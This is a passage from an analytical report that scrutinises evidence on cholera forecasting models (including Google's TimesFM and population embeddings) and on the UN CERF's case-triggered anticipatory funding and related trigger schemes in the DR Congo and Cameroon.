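Bell and colleagues also do not say how large the errors were. According to WHO, the country reported 71,147 cases in 2025, or about 1,400 a week. If Prophet's typical error was 1,000 cases a week, TimesFM's was about 650, which would still be too large for planning hospital beds. If Prophet's was 200, TimesFM's was about 130, which would be useful. They do not say how many 20-week periods they forecast either. If there was only one, the result may depend heavily on whether cases were rising or falling at the time.

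The 32.7 per cent reduction in error with weather data can be read in two ways. If Prophet's error is set at 100, TimesFM's error with case counts alone is 64.6. If the 32.7 per cent is relative to Prophet, adding weather raised TimesFM's error slightly, to 67.3. If it is relative to TimesFM with case counts alone, which fits the wording better, adding weather reduced the error to 43.5. That would be a very large gain, considering how little weather added to other models of cholera.

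To support a gain that large, the paper would also need to explain where its weather data came from. Bell and colleagues write that they used weather forecasts, but the Google weather service they describe forecasts only ten days ahead, and the cholera forecast covered 20 weeks. If they filled the later weeks with weather observed later, the model had information that no ministry could have had at the time, which would be leakage. The paper's methods appendix does not describe the cholera test.

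Five months later, Matias and Howell (2026), in *How Google Earth AI's planetary intelligence is supporting global public health*, wrote that combining TimesFM, the embeddings and weather data had improved the accuracy of cholera forecasts by "over 35%" compared with "standard models". They were almost certainly referring to the same test, since both publications describe the same collaboration and Matias was an author of both. But the 35.4 per cent improvement in that test came from TimesFM using case counts alone. It was also for national forecasts and relative to one named tool, whereas Matias and Howell describe a "sub-national" model and do not name the baseline.

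The statement could still be literally true, because the combination may have beaten Prophet by well over 35 per cent. On the second reading of the weather figure, the gain would be about 56 per cent even before adding the embeddings. It isn't clear from the published results whether the statement is true. In those results, the embeddings, the most novel part of the system, reduced the regional error by only 5 per cent.

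### A weekly ranking of health zones

In the 2026 study, Muslim and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees to estimate the chance that a cholera outbreak would emerge in each health zone within one, two, four or eight weeks. They trained one version of the model on a zone's history and another on the same history plus the 200 numbers. They did not use TimesFM for cholera, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the 35.4 per cent figure.

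The history consists of 12 covariates:

- the number of suspected cases one, two and four weeks earlier
- total cases over the previous 12, 26 and 52 weeks
- the highest weekly count and the total number of cases on record
- the number of weeks since the zone last reported a case
- population
- two numbers that mark the time of year

They trained the models on 722 weeks of data, up to the end of October 2023, and tested them on the next 89 weeks. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and averaged the predictions. This table gives the results for all health zones. The numbers in brackets are the counts of correct entries in the weekly lists.

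| Lead time | PR-AUC, history | PR-AUC, with embeddings | p-value | Precision@5, history | Precision@5, with embeddings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.293 | 0.297 | 0.72 | 0.284 (125 of 440) | 0.261 (115 of 440) | 0.103 |
| 2 weeks | 0.299 | 0.286 | 0.23 | 0.301 (131 of 435) | 0.313 (136 of 435) | 0.52 |
| 4 weeks | 0.283 | 0.311 | 0.019 | 0.344 (146 of 425) | 0.391 (166 of 425) | 0.019 |
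| 8 weeks | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.064 | 0.356 (144 of 405) | 0.420 (170 of 405) | 0.013 |

The embeddings made no clear difference at one or two weeks. Muslim and colleagues explain that recent cases already contain most of the useful information for forecasts that short. This is plausible, because a zone with 40 cases this week is likely to have more next week, whatever its residents search for. At four weeks, both measures improved. At eight weeks, the list of five improved, but the gain in PR-AUC did not meet the team's own standard for significance after they adjusted for making eight comparisons. They nevertheless call it significant in the text of the paper.

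The p-values are probably too small. Muslim and colleagues treated each week as independent evidence, but at a lead of eight weeks, the labels for two successive weeks share seven of their eight possible starting weeks. If the embeddings help to identify one large outbreak early, they can improve the list for two months in a row. The 81 weekly lists span only about ten separate eight-week periods. The team allowed for this in the same paper's dengue forecasts by resampling the data in blocks of three months or more. The same method would show how strong the evidence is for the cholera result.

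### Two correct zones out of five

Eight weeks ahead, the average list of five zones contained 2.10 correct zones with the embeddings and 1.78 without them. The embeddings therefore added 26 correct zones over 81 weeks, or about one every three weeks. Five zones chosen at random would have included about 0.12 correct ones a week, so most of the list's accuracy comes from case records that the ministry already has.

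A ministry that sent supplies to all five listed zones would still have sent them to about three zones a week where no outbreak emerged in time. It would also have missed most of the places that needed them, since the 170 correct entries cover 22 per cent of the 776 positive zone-weeks, compared with 19 per cent for a list based on history alone. Much of the shortfall is due to the shortness of the list, as even a perfect list of five could have covered only about half of the positive zone-weeks.

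The 26 extra entries could all come from three or four outbreaks, because one emerging outbreak can be a correct answer for eight weeks or more. Muslim and colleagues do not report how many separate outbreaks each version predicted, or how early it first listed them. A health ministry would need both figures to judge whether the embeddings are worth using.

The paper describes the benefit as a lead time of four to eight weeks, but the positives at eight weeks include zones where an outbreak begins within a week. There were 323 positives at one week, so these zones, which are the easiest to spot, probably made up roughly 40 per cent of the 776 positives at eight weeks. The embeddings did not help at one week, so their extra correct entries may well have come from outbreaks that began later. The team could check this by counting only outbreaks that began in weeks five to eight.

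### Most of the gain was in endemic zones

Muslim and colleagues also made separate lists for the 15 endemic zones and the 340 sporadic ones. The 48 zones without any recorded cholera had no outbreaks to predict, so the study gives no evidence that the embeddings can predict a zone's first outbreak.

| Zones | Lead time | PR-AUC, history | PR-AUC, with embeddings | p-value | Precision@5, history | Precision@5, with embeddings | p-value |
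|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endemic | 4 weeks | 0.421 | 0.473 | 0.024 | 0.308 | 0.320 | 0.47 |
| Endemic | 8 weeks | 0.414 | 0.445 | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.398 | 0.001 |
| Sporadic | 4 weeks | 0.213 | 0.240 | 0.059 | 0.228 | 0.254 | 0.40 |
| Sporadic | 8 weeks | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.99 | 0.244 | 0.254 | 0.99 |

At a lead time of eight weeks, the embeddings added 26 correct entries to the lists for endemic zones but only four to those for sporadic zones. The endemic list was better with the embeddings in 23 weeks, worse in three and equally good in the other 55. Yet at least 63 per cent of the positive zone-weeks were in sporadic zones. The improvement was therefore clearest in endemic zones, where cholera is least surprising and a ministry would expect to keep supplies anyway.

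Choosing among endemic zones is also easier because so many of their weeks were positive. The share was up to 23.4 per cent of eligible weeks, so five zones picked at random would include about 1.2 correct ones. History raises this to 1.7 and the embeddings to 2.0. Some of these positives may not have been new outbreaks, because the outbreak label also counts zones with steady cholera.

Warnings are potentially more useful in sporadic zones than in endemic ones. At four weeks, PR-AUC rose by about the same percentage in both, but the increase in sporadic zones narrowly missed statistical significance. At eight weeks, there was no gain in sporadic zones. The difference between four and eight weeks could be chance, or the embeddings could help a little at four weeks but not at eight. Another year or two of data would help to tell which.

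### Useful data or just a name tag

The 200 numbers for each health zone stay the same in every week of the data, so the model may use them only to identify the zone and learn how often outbreaks emerged there in the past. In that case, the search and place data would appear to help the model, but the zone's name would have helped as much.

The embeddings could improve forecasts by identifying the zone, since the 12 history covariates do not include its name or location. The covariates do include a zone's total and highest case counts, which indicate much about its long-term risk, but two zones with the same totals may differ in how often they have outbreaks or in which season. Identifying a zone would help most where the training data contain many outbreaks, and at longer lead times, when recent cases are less informative. The clearest gains were in endemic zones at four and eight weeks,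 which fits this explanation just as well as the idea that the embeddings capture something about how people live.

Muslim and colleagues report no control that tests this for cholera. They could have given the model random numbers for each zone, shuffled the real embeddings among zones, or added the zone's name. If the gain had remained, the content of the embeddings would not have caused it. They ran similar controls elsewhere in the paper. For postpartum depression, they compared the real embeddings with random and shuffled ones, and also tried plain location labels. For vaccination near the Canadian border, they randomly reassigned the Canadian data among American counties 999 times.

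For postpartum depression, the real embeddings did better than random ones in states that the model had not seen in training, where it could not benefit from recognising a place. The difference in AUC was only 0.0047, but it suggests that the standard embeddings contain some real information about places. It is weaker evidence that the Congolese embeddings do, because the team made those by a different method from much sparser data.

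The embeddings could also be a proxy for location. Neighbouring zones have similar weather, so the environmental data partly indicate a zone's region. The history covariates don't include cases in neighbouring zones, even though cholera often spreads from one zone to the next. Adding those cases, or just latitude and longitude, might improve the forecasts as much as the embeddings do.

The ministry would need Google's data only if their content improves the forecast. If the benefit comes from a zone's identity or location, the ministry can get it for free from its own records.

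### No separate test of weather or sanitation

The embeddings combine search, place and environmental data, and Muslim and colleagues did not test the three separately, so the cholera result cannot show whether weather improved the forecasts. That was the most uncertain part of the 2025 test. The weather data in the embeddings are also fixed and cover conditions only up to October 2023. They can show that one zone tends to be wetter than another, but not that this month's rain was unusually heavy.

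The study also has no measure of piped water, toilets or poverty. Sikder and colleagues found that data on water and sanitation alone could distinguish high-incidence districts moderately well, so a version of the model with those data would be a natural comparison. Muslim and colleagues compared the embeddings with census data for estimating heart disease deaths in the United States. For counties with no death records, the better of their two types of model had an average error of 42.1 deaths with census data and 45.0 with the embeddings. When they had ten years of earlier deaths for every county, the two sources were about equally useful. Neither result shows which would work better for cholera in the Congo, where surveys are older and less complete than the American census.

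### A snapshot of the people who are online

The model uses the same snapshot for every week from 2010 to 2025. If a displacement camp opened in a health zone in 2024, the case history would eventually reflect any cholera there, but the embeddings would still describe the zone as it was before. The embeddings can help the model predict when outbreaks will happen only in combination with other covariates, for example if zones with a certain climate tend to have outbreaks in a certain season.

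Google can update its standard embeddings every month. Bell and colleagues found that in some seasons, monthly versions predicted emergency visits for flu, COVID-19 and another respiratory virus in the United States better than a fixed version. The benefit was largest in autumn and winter, when these diseases were most common. Nobody has shown this for cholera, and Muslim and colleagues describe the advantage of monthly updates as a hypothesis that they did not demonstrate in their experiments.

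Monthly updates would be harder to make in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where only 19.7 per cent of the population used the internet in 2024. Muslim and colleagues had to combine six months of data to collect enough searches. This would hide a sudden rise in searches about diarrhoea in the week before patients reached a clinic, making search data much less useful as an early warning.

People who are online also probably live mostly in towns and have more money than average, while people who drink from rivers and unprotected wells are less likely to own a smartphone. The search data and the estimates of how busy places are may therefore describe the people least at risk. Weather and air quality data don't have this bias, which is another reason to test the three sources separately.

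Nigeria offers some evidence of how the embeddings perform in such conditions. Bell and colleagues report results for 17 countries, of which Nigeria is the only one in Africa. They used the embeddings to estimate population density in held-out regions. The embeddings explained 52 per cent of the variation in Nigeria, compared with at least 85 per cent in every other country. Sparse online activity is a likely reason, though inaccurate population figures or boundaries could also contribute. Many more Nigerians than Congolese are online, so the problem may be worse in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

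Muslim and colleagues suggest that the embeddings are generally most useful one to two months ahead. Their dengue forecasts for Mexico improved at one month but not at three or six, which roughly matches the cholera result. But Bell and colleagues report the opposite for dengue in Brazil, where the embeddings helped TimesFM most at longer range, raising the share of variation it explained from 50 to 69 per cent at six months and from 46 to 66 per cent at twelve. Because the results differ this much for the same disease, the one-to-two-month window may be a coincidence. Extending the cholera test to three and six months would be a simple way to check.

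### "Prospective" forecasts from archived records

Muslim and colleagues tested their cholera forecasts on archived data, although they call the test "prospective". The test period ended in July 2025, and the study appeared in October 2026. The test was a temporal holdout with a sensible cut-off date and no retraining during the test period, which is a much stronger design than the random splits behind many of the near-perfect scores in other studies. But the team published no forecasts before the outcomes were known, and no ministry used them.

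In live use, the most recent counts would be less complete than the archived ones, so both versions of the model would probably do worse. The embeddings might then be relatively more valuable, because they do not depend on last week's reports. Determining which effect is larger would require a live test.

The forecasts will be difficult to check independently because national rules restrict access to the weekly cholera records and the analysis code is available only on request. Outside partners analysed the health data for the paper's other case studies, but the cholera team consisted of staff from Google and WHO's regional office. The Google employees on the paper disclose that they own shares in Google's parent company.

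A live test would take comparatively little effort. Each week, the team could publish four lists of five zones: one based on history, one based on history and the embeddings, one based on history and the zones' names, and one that ranks zones by their latest case counts. The last list is the closest to current practice, since the Centre for Humanitarian Data reports that the UN's emergency fund released money for Congolese provinces in March and May 2025 in response to rising cases.

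## Emergency funds released by a trigger

Since December 2022, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) has had an agreement to pay up to 750,000 dollars in emergency money for cholera in the Democratic Republic of the Congo when recorded cases in a health zone stay exceptionally high for three weeks. The payments depend on these recorded cases rather than on a forecast such as Google's weekly list of five zones. CERF has made six such payments. UN officials say they helped contain outbreaks and save lives, but the published results include no comparison with similar zones that did not get help. In 2025, the country had its worst cholera outbreak in 25 years.

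### Money that arrived at the peak

Agencies call this kind of funding anticipatory action. They agree in advance on a trigger, what each of them will do and who will pay. *Integrating anticipatory action in disease outbreak preparedness and response* (Alcayna, Kellerhaus and colleagues, 2025) defines it as acting ahead of a predicted hazard to prevent or reduce its effects on people. Since 2014, agencies have used it mainly for extreme weather such as cyclones and droughts. By November 2022, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) had paid out $73 million for pilots in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Somalia, Niger and Nepal, according to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, whose head decides on the fund's payments.

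Between 2005 and 2025, CERF gave more than 150 million dollars to fight cholera outbreaks. *Cholera and the Case for Anticipatory Action*, an OCHA report by Katch, quotes CERF's chief, Michael Jensen, as saying that the money often arrived at the peak. In Nigeria in 2021, CERF gave 6 million dollars when cases had already passed 85,000 and one in ten patients in some areas had died. Grants made before the peak were usually 1 to 2 million dollars.

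Jensen's comparison does not show how much an early grant would have saved. Agencies with few patients ask for less money than agencies with 85,000, whatever happens next, and some of the outbreaks that got small early grants might have stayed small anyway. A fair comparison would need everyone's total spending on each outbreak, from start to finish. It is still reasonable to expect some saving, because cholera spreads fast and the first measures against it are cheap. According to Katch, a packet of rehydration salts costs 6 cents and making 250 litres of water safe costs one dollar.

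Before 2022, the Democratic Republic of the Congo received more of CERF's rapid-response money for cholera than any other country, but its national cholera plan had received no funding.

### The three scenarios

OCHA designed the Congolese scheme with the health ministry's cholera programme, UNICEF and WHO. The UN and aid organisations working in the country approved it on 8 December 2022, and the UN's humanitarian coordinator there signed it six days later. CERF set aside up to 3 million dollars for a two-year pilot, enough for four payments.

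| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | North Kivu, South Kivu, Tanganyika, Haut-Lomami and Haut-Katanga, where cholera is endemic | The same five provinces | The rest of the country |
| Trigger | A health zone at the highest alert level for three weeks in a row, with a laboratory-confirmed case there in the past month | A sudden shock, such as a flood or mass displacement, for which the head of OCHA approves a CERF emergency grant | The same as in scenario 1 |
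| Maximum payments | Two | One | One |

The alert level in scenarios 1 and 3 depends on three weekly figures for each health zone: suspected cases, deaths, and suspected cases relative to population. OCHA compares each figure with the records since January 2020 and with the previous week's figure.

| Alert level | Percentile in the records | Increase in cases over the previous week |
|---|---|---|
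| 0 | 0–50 | Up to 2 times |
| 1 | 50–95 | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 | 95–99 | 3 to 4 times |
| 3 | 99–100 | More than 4 times |

A figure above the 99th percentile is higher than 99 per cent of those on record. In its document, OCHA does not explain how to combine the percentile with the weekly increase. If a zone needed both, its cases would have to more than quadruple three weeks in a row, which is more than 64-fold growth, such as from five cases to more than 320. More likely, either one is enough. The percentile must then account for almost all triggers, since 64-fold growth in three weeks is so rare.

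OCHA updates the percentiles every three months, so a large epidemic raises the number of cases needed for the next payment. It also calculates them separately for the endemic provinces and the rest of the country, which lets a smaller outbreak trigger a payment in places that usually have little cholera.

The document gives no fixed number of cases. *A simulation-based policy analysis of anticipatory action for cholera outbreaks* puts OCHA's threshold at 15 cases a day, which may roughly match the percentile in Nyiragongo, the zone that supplied much of the paper's data. Three weeks at that rate would be 315 cases, about three times the number that Muslim and colleagues count as the start of an outbreak.

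### How early the money can come

The trigger can release money only after an outbreak has begun, though it can do so before the peak. In the endemic provinces, local health staff enter cases in an online database in real time. Elsewhere, OCHA relies on a national database that runs two to three weeks behind. The trigger also requires three weeks at the highest alert level, so money for a non-endemic province cannot come until five or six weeks after the surge began. If each patient infects others about five days later on average, seven or eight rounds of infection can occur in that time.

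Scenario 2 is the only one that can release money before anyone has cholera. In this scenario, CERF pays for cholera measures if the head of OCHA has already decided to fund the response to a disaster. There is no threshold for rainfall or for the number of displaced people. OCHA's example is the 2021 eruption of Nyiragongo, after which CERF paid for water, sanitation and health care in camps. According to the published accounts, rising cases triggered all six payments since 2023, so scenario 2 has apparently never been used.

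OCHA decided against using forecasts because, according to its document, models that predict the very start of an outbreak were not reliable enough to trigger payments. *Landscape of Anticipatory Action for Health in a Changing Climate*, from Tufts University's Feinstein International Center, similarly says that most attempts to predict cholera outbreaks have had limited success, and that much of the models' predictive ability comes from following the first cases.

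Some specialists do not regard the Congolese approach as anticipation. An expert in Uganda told the Tufts team that acting on confirmed cases is "response now", because the event has already happened. OCHA says the scheme anticipates a large outbreak by acting on a small one. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the difference matters when judging results. Much of the delay in earlier responses came from raising money after an outbreak had grown. If the scheme's benefit comes from having money and plans ready, a better forecast may add little.

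### Six payments

*Anticipatory action supports people at risk of a cholera outbreak*, from the Anticipation Hub, a platform where agencies share their experience of this work, lists four payments since the start of 2025. Katch describes the two payments in 2023 and gives the number of people helped. Her figures for 2025 are the number of people the agencies planned to help.

| Month | Place | People helped or to be helped |
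|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | North and South Kivu, after a rise in the Nyiragongo health zone | More than 230,000 |
| June 2023 | Tanganyika, after a rise in the Kiambi health zone | More than 225,000 |
| March 2025 | North Kivu | 122,000 |
| May 2025 | Maniema and Tshopo | 139,000 |
| July 2025 | Kinshasa | Not given |
| February 2026 | Haut-Lomami, after a rise in the Butuma health zone | Not given |

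The limits on payments help to explain the 21-month gap after June 2023. Both payments that year came under scenario 1, which allowed only two. For the rest of the pilot, further cases in the five endemic provinces could not release more money, although half of the 3 million dollars remained unspent. The agencies agreed on a new version of the scheme in March 2025. Its limits must be looser, because CERF paid for two outbreaks in non-endemic provinces within about two months, whereas the pilot allowed only one such payment.

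WHO and UNICEF spend the money according to a plan made in advance. UNICEF sends teams to the homes of suspected patients and their neighbours to disinfect the houses, hand out supplies and look for more cases. WHO's teams disinfect each patient's home and 20 others around it, and chlorinate water where people collect it. WHO also supplies rapid tests and treatment kits and trains health workers. Both agencies can work in any zone they are concerned about, even if cases there have not reached the threshold.

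After the first payment, teams responded to 85 per cent of suspected cases within 24 hours and 93 per cent within 48 hours, according to Katch. They disinfected more than 24,500 homes in 21 days and set up two water purification plants and 18 treatment facilities. In Tanganyika, the agencies opened 380 chlorination points, cleaned 80 wells and built 40 permanent water points near rivers and lakes.

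Some independent evidence supports such measures. The Tufts team cites a randomised trial in Bangladesh in which measures aimed at patients' households and contacts reduced cholera by 47 per cent, and a study in Haiti that found that responding quickly to cases could reduce their final number by 76 per cent. But people do not always use the supplies they are given. In a review of acute emergencies, no more than 20 per cent of people took up water purification products, though more did so when they also received instruction. Some of the 455,000 Congolese people counted as reached in 2023 may therefore have benefited very little.

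### A fatality rate of 0.27 per cent

Katch reports that the share of patients who died fell to 0.27 per cent in the zones targeted in early 2023, well below the usual target of 1 per cent.

She gives no figure for similar zones without the money, so national figures are the nearest comparison. OCHA reports 18,507 cases and 296 deaths in the country in 2022, a fatality rate of 1.6 per cent. UNICEF USA's *Children in DR Congo facing worst cholera outbreak in six years* reports at least 31,342 cases and 230 deaths in the first seven months of 2023, a rate of 0.73 per cent. The national rate fell by more than half in a year when CERF's money covered only some zones. About two-thirds of the 2023 cases were in North Kivu, so CERF's work there may explain part of the national fall, as may other aid to the camps around Goma.

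A fatality rate can also fall because more mild cases are counted, even if no lives are saved. Suppose clinics record 1,000 patients and ten deaths, a rate of 1 per cent. If home visits and extra testing then find another 2,700 people with milder illness, none of whom die, the rate falls to 0.27 per cent. The agencies increased testing, so this probably explains some of the improvement.

Deaths at home may be missing as well. OCHA's framework document describes the fatality rate as covering people who die after admission to a health facility. It is unclear whether the 0.27 per cent follows that definition, but leaving out other deaths can lower the rate considerably. The international Red Cross federation (IFRC, 2026) reports 1,094 suspected cases and 26 deaths in one week of February 2026, with only six of the deaths in health facilities. The fatality rate is 2.4 per cent with all 26 deaths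 and 0.5 per cent with only those six.

### Would the outbreaks have ended anyway?

Katch also writes that early action helped reverse the trend in North and South Kivu between February and May 2023. Yet North Kivu had more than 21,400 cases in the first seven months of that year, compared with 5,120 in all of 2022. Both can be true if cases fell temporarily in the targeted zones while the province's total stayed high.

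The surge does not prove that the payment failed. UNICEF's *Humanitarian Situation Report No. 1* (2023) describes worsening conflict and more than 1.44 million people displaced in the first half of 2023, which would have made cholera worse regardless of the CERF payment. North Kivu might have had even more cases without the money, but the published figures include no estimate of how many, so they cannot show whether the payment helped.

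In Tanganyika, the outbreak fell below the epidemic threshold in all five targeted zones. The response may not have caused this fall, because the trigger selects zones when their cases are unusually high. After three weeks in the top 1 per cent of the records, a zone's cases are more likely to fall than to stay that high, even if nobody intervenes. Comparing cases before and after the payment will therefore tend to make any response look successful.

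The Congolese surveillance records could provide a better comparison. Researchers could apply the trigger to each week since 2020 and find every zone that met it, including those that got no money because the scheme did not yet exist or had reached its limits. If cases fell faster in the zones that got money, that would be much better evidence of an effect. The comparison would need to allow for displacement and other aid, but it would not require agencies to withhold help.

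The same exercise would show how often the trigger is met too late or by an outbreak that soon fades. OCHA and its partners publish a notice when cases meet the trigger and CERF pays. These notices leave out large outbreaks that never met the trigger and zones that met it when no payment was allowed. Without counts of these, nobody can calculate the trigger's sensitivity and precision, which are needed to compare it fairly with a forecasting model.

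OCHA planned to study the pilot through household surveys a few weeks and about three months after a payment, a report on how the work went, ethics research by the University of Toronto, and computer models of what would have happened otherwise. It planned to compare the results with earlier, slower responses, but not with similar zones over the same period.

Bowman and Manialawy (2024) studied the pilot through interviews in the Goma area. The Tufts team calls their study independent, although it closely resembles the ethical research that OCHA had arranged. They found serious obstacles to early action in eastern Congo and recommended lasting disease surveillance, permanent treatment facilities and a fairer division of work and credit between partners. The people interviewed were gravely concerned about whether those in charge acted independently of their own and their agencies' interests.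 The study helps explain what went wrong, but interviews cannot show how many cases the payments prevented.

### The simulation behind "40 per cent fewer deaths"

Katch argues for early action by citing research showing that it can prevent up to 40 per cent of deaths. The figure, which the Centre for Humanitarian Data repeats, comes from a simulation of a different country in *Simulation-Based Assessment of Cholera Epidemic Response* (Loo, Aguiar and Kopainsky, 2022).

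A model of an epidemic in Al-Hudaydah, Yemen, in an area with about 3.2 million people, had 1,468 deaths in its base version and 891 with an early response, a reduction of 39 per cent. Infections fell by only 18 per cent. According to the later Congolese study, the early response was compared with measures that began a year later, at the end of the epidemic. The 39 per cent reduction in deaths is therefore a poor guide to the benefit of receiving money a few weeks sooner.

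The Congolese study adapted the Yemeni model to a made-up health zone that resembles Nyiragongo. In one version, the agencies start work on 25 October 2022, when cases reach 15 a day. In the other, they wait until the government declares an outbreak on 14 December. In both versions, vaccination begins in mid-January 2023.

| Time after 25 October 2022 | Infections with the later response | Infections with early action | Difference |
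|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 141,417 | 106,988 | −24% |
| 6 months | 266,349 | 192,832 | −28% |
| 15 months | 500,513 | 490,222 | −2% |

Early action mostly postponed infections. The extra measures stopped in December 2022, protection from a single vaccine dose faded after six months, and many people who had escaped the first wave caught cholera in the second. A delay is still useful if a ministry uses it to vaccinate people or repair the water supply, but a report covering only the first six months would greatly overstate how long the benefit lasted.

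Even the short-term gain of 24 per cent may come partly from an extra measure rather than only from acting sooner, because only the early version includes teams that visit patients' homes and neighbours. The researchers would need to run the same measures with two different starting dates to measure the effect of timing alone.

The simulated dates also differ from the actual ones. CERF's first payment came in January 2023, after the declaration that the simulation uses as its late starting point. It could hardly have come in October, because the humanitarian coordinator did not sign the agreement until 14 December. One of the study's five authors works at OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data, which monitors the trigger, so the study is not an independent evaluation.

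### The record outbreak of 2025

CERF made three of its payments in 2025. CERF's *Preventing and treating cholera in Goma* (2025) reports some 33,800 cases and 757 deaths in the DRC from January to June. The Star's *Worst DRC cholera outbreak in 25 years needs increased response* (2026) reports more than 71,800 suspected cases and over 2,000 deaths by the end of the year. About 2.8 per cent of patients died, ten times the rate that Katch reports for the zones targeted in 2023.

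The payments were too small to control an epidemic of that size. They totalled 2.25 million dollars, or about 31 dollars for each suspected case in the country. A larger programme also failed to reach most patients. UNICEF's *Assessment of the cholera response* reports that the agency's teams responded to 18,085 cases in 2025, which is about a quarter of the national total. They carried out 97.1 per cent of these responses within 48 hours, but this figure excludes the patients they never reached. UNICEF acknowledges that its teams could not always get to the most remote places.

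The spread of cholera beyond the endemic provinces made the work harder, because the teams that knew the disease well were in the east and some of the worst outbreaks were elsewhere. UNICEF sent mobile teams to train 792 people in Tshopo, Maniema and Équateur. Kinshasa received CERF money in July 2025, but by March 2026 the Red Cross was starting an emergency operation there.

The record year contradicts any broad claim that the scheme had brought Congolese cholera under control, though the money may still have prevented cases where agencies spent it. The Centre for Humanitarian Data describes the outcome of the 2023 payments as "outbreaks under control", but one of the same provinces, North Kivu, needed another payment two years later.

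### Simple triggers and earlier signals

Katch concludes that triggers "can be simple and don't require a complex predictive model". The pilot partly supports this, since a rule that officials can check in a spreadsheet was enough to release money several times, and agencies could start work within days. The pilot did not test a forecasting model alongside the rule, so it cannot show whether a model would have released the money earlier or sent it to better places.

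A simple rule has the practical advantage, not captured by accuracy scores, that the ministry, donors and agencies can all see why a payment was made. Alcayna and colleagues warn that overly complex triggers are hard to monitor and interpret, and they recommend case counts as a basic part of any trigger. They report that, as of July 2025, no humanitarian agency had begun operating a scheme that released money based on an outbreak forecast. A Médecins Sans Frontières team was building a malaria model for South Sudan but had no formal agreement to release funds based on it.

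Katch also wants more research on climate signals, which might let agencies act before anyone reports a case. Alcayna and colleagues describe how much warning time different signals could give.

| Signal | Time to act | Certainty that an outbreak will follow |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | Days | High |
| Forecast of extreme weather | 3 to 10 days | Depends on the local link between weather and disease |
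| Flooding, displacement or overcrowding, followed by cases | Possibly weeks | Rises when cases appear |
| Forecast from an outbreak model | Weeks to months | Depends on the model |

They expect agencies to combine these signals. A weak early signal could release a small sum for cheap measures that are useful even if no outbreak follows, such as hygiene campaigns and moving chlorine tablets to the area. Confirmed cases would then release the larger sum.

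### Rain, then cases, in Cameroon

The Cameroon Red Cross (2024) has written a plan of this kind, with two triggers that a district must meet in order.

Heavy rain or flooding comes first. The rain must average at least 50 millimetres a day for four days, or a flood must affect more than 2,000 people. The Red Cross then has about two months for slower preparations. The second trigger applies for the next three months and requires any one of the following:

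- five cases of acute watery diarrhoea in one week, reported by Red Cross volunteers and checked by a supervisor
- five suspected cholera cases in one week, reported by the health ministry
- one confirmed case in a neighbouring district, including one across the border

Volunteers can report illness before patients reach a clinic. In the Uvira health zone in the Congo, health workers investigated 304 alerts from Red Cross volunteers over about two years and classified all of them as suspected cholera. Cameroon's volunteers covered only 23 districts when the plan was written, and the ministry was not telling the Red Cross whether their alerts were correct.

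The Cameroonian team first tried to predict cholera with statistical models. A random forest explained 89 per cent of the variation in the training data but none in the test data, where a linear regression explained less than 3 per cent. The team blamed poor data and chose fixed thresholds instead. It found no reliable statistical link between rain and cholera, but kept rain as a trigger because of earlier research, its own experience and the floods of August 2022. Cases rose about two months after those floods.

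It then applied the triggers to records from 2021 to 2023. Rain exceeded its threshold 39 times, and suspected cases then exceeded theirs six times. If those six were the only outbreaks that followed, the rain trigger had a precision of about 15 per cent. The full plan would have started once, in two priority districts, Japoma and Njombe Penja.

That single activation would have come on 1 October 2022, a year after the start of Cameroon's worst cholera epidemic in decades, which had caused 6,652 suspected cases and 132 deaths by April 2022. The team lacked the data to test the other two case triggers. These might have worked sooner, but neither can release money unless heavy rain or a flood has come first. The plan attributes the 2021 outbreak to a probable lack of drinking water. Its designers had considered drought as a trigger but rejected it because, they argued, droughts do not cause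 cholera epidemics in a tropical country like Cameroon.

The plan nevertheless gives all its triggers a false alarm rate of zero, because they use observations instead of forecasts. But an accurate observation can still cause a false alarm, as when a rain gauge correctly records 50 millimetres and no cholera follows. Even the case trigger can give false alarms, since the plan itself estimates an 80 per cent chance that five suspected cases include at least one confirmed case.

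A good trigger would also not be enough by itself. The Cameroon Red Cross found that its supplies often expired in storage, and that local branches could use stock set aside for one project on another without telling the first project's manager. The Red Cross reports only the exercise on past records, and no real activation up to the end of 2024.

### Mozambique

According to the Anticipation Hub, OCHA and its partners hoped to have a cholera scheme ready by the end of 2021 and planned to test the idea in Yemen, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Congolese scheme started a year late. In 2025, Katch described the Mozambican scheme as still under development and did not give its trigger. According to the Tufts team, one obstacle to such schemes is that many governments are reluctant to share local case counts.

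Alcayna and colleagues describe a Mozambican Red Cross plan that releases money when the national weather service forecasts, 72 hours ahead, that a cyclone will reach land with winds of at least 120 kilometres an hour. The plan needs no cholera data. A storm of that strength comes about once every five years. Volunteers use the three days before landfall to hand out buckets, soap and water purification tablets and to refresh their training in how to use them.

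This is strictly anticipatory because people receive the supplies before the storm damages their wells and latrines. It needs no cholera forecast because a strong cyclone justifies the supplies whether or not cholera follows. The cyclone trigger would not help with outbreaks that begin in a drought, in a displacement camp or after ordinary seasonal rain.

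## How vaccines, supplies and water projects are allocated

Forecasts play almost no part in deciding where cholera vaccine and water projects go. Emergency vaccine goes to outbreaks that have already begun, and ministries mainly use five to fifteen years of case records to choose areas for preventive vaccination and better water. These records can be misleading because the list of places with the most cholera changes within a few years. Forecasts would be an improvement only if they were more accurate than the records and there were enough vaccine, money and staff to act on them.

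### Emergency doses and preventive campaigns

A country with an outbreak can request oral vaccine from a global stockpile that Gavi pays for. WHO, UNICEF, the Red Cross federation and Médecins Sans Frontières decide on requests together, using evidence of the outbreak and the country's vaccination plan. A forecast that cholera will arrive in eight weeks would not normally be enough to get a request approved.

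The vaccine stockpile should hold five million doses for emergencies. It averaged 2.6 million in August 2025, according to WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of cholera* (2025), even though manufacturers made a record of at least seven million doses that month. A long shortage had already led WHO to replace two-dose emergency campaigns with single-dose ones.

For preventive campaigns, a country applies to Gavi with a multi-year plan that lists the areas it wants to vaccinate. Ministries generally choose these areas with a method from the Global Task Force on Cholera Control (GTFCC), and they use the same method to decide where to improve water, sanitation and treatment. When doses are short, emergencies usually get them before preventive campaigns do.

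### How a district becomes a priority area

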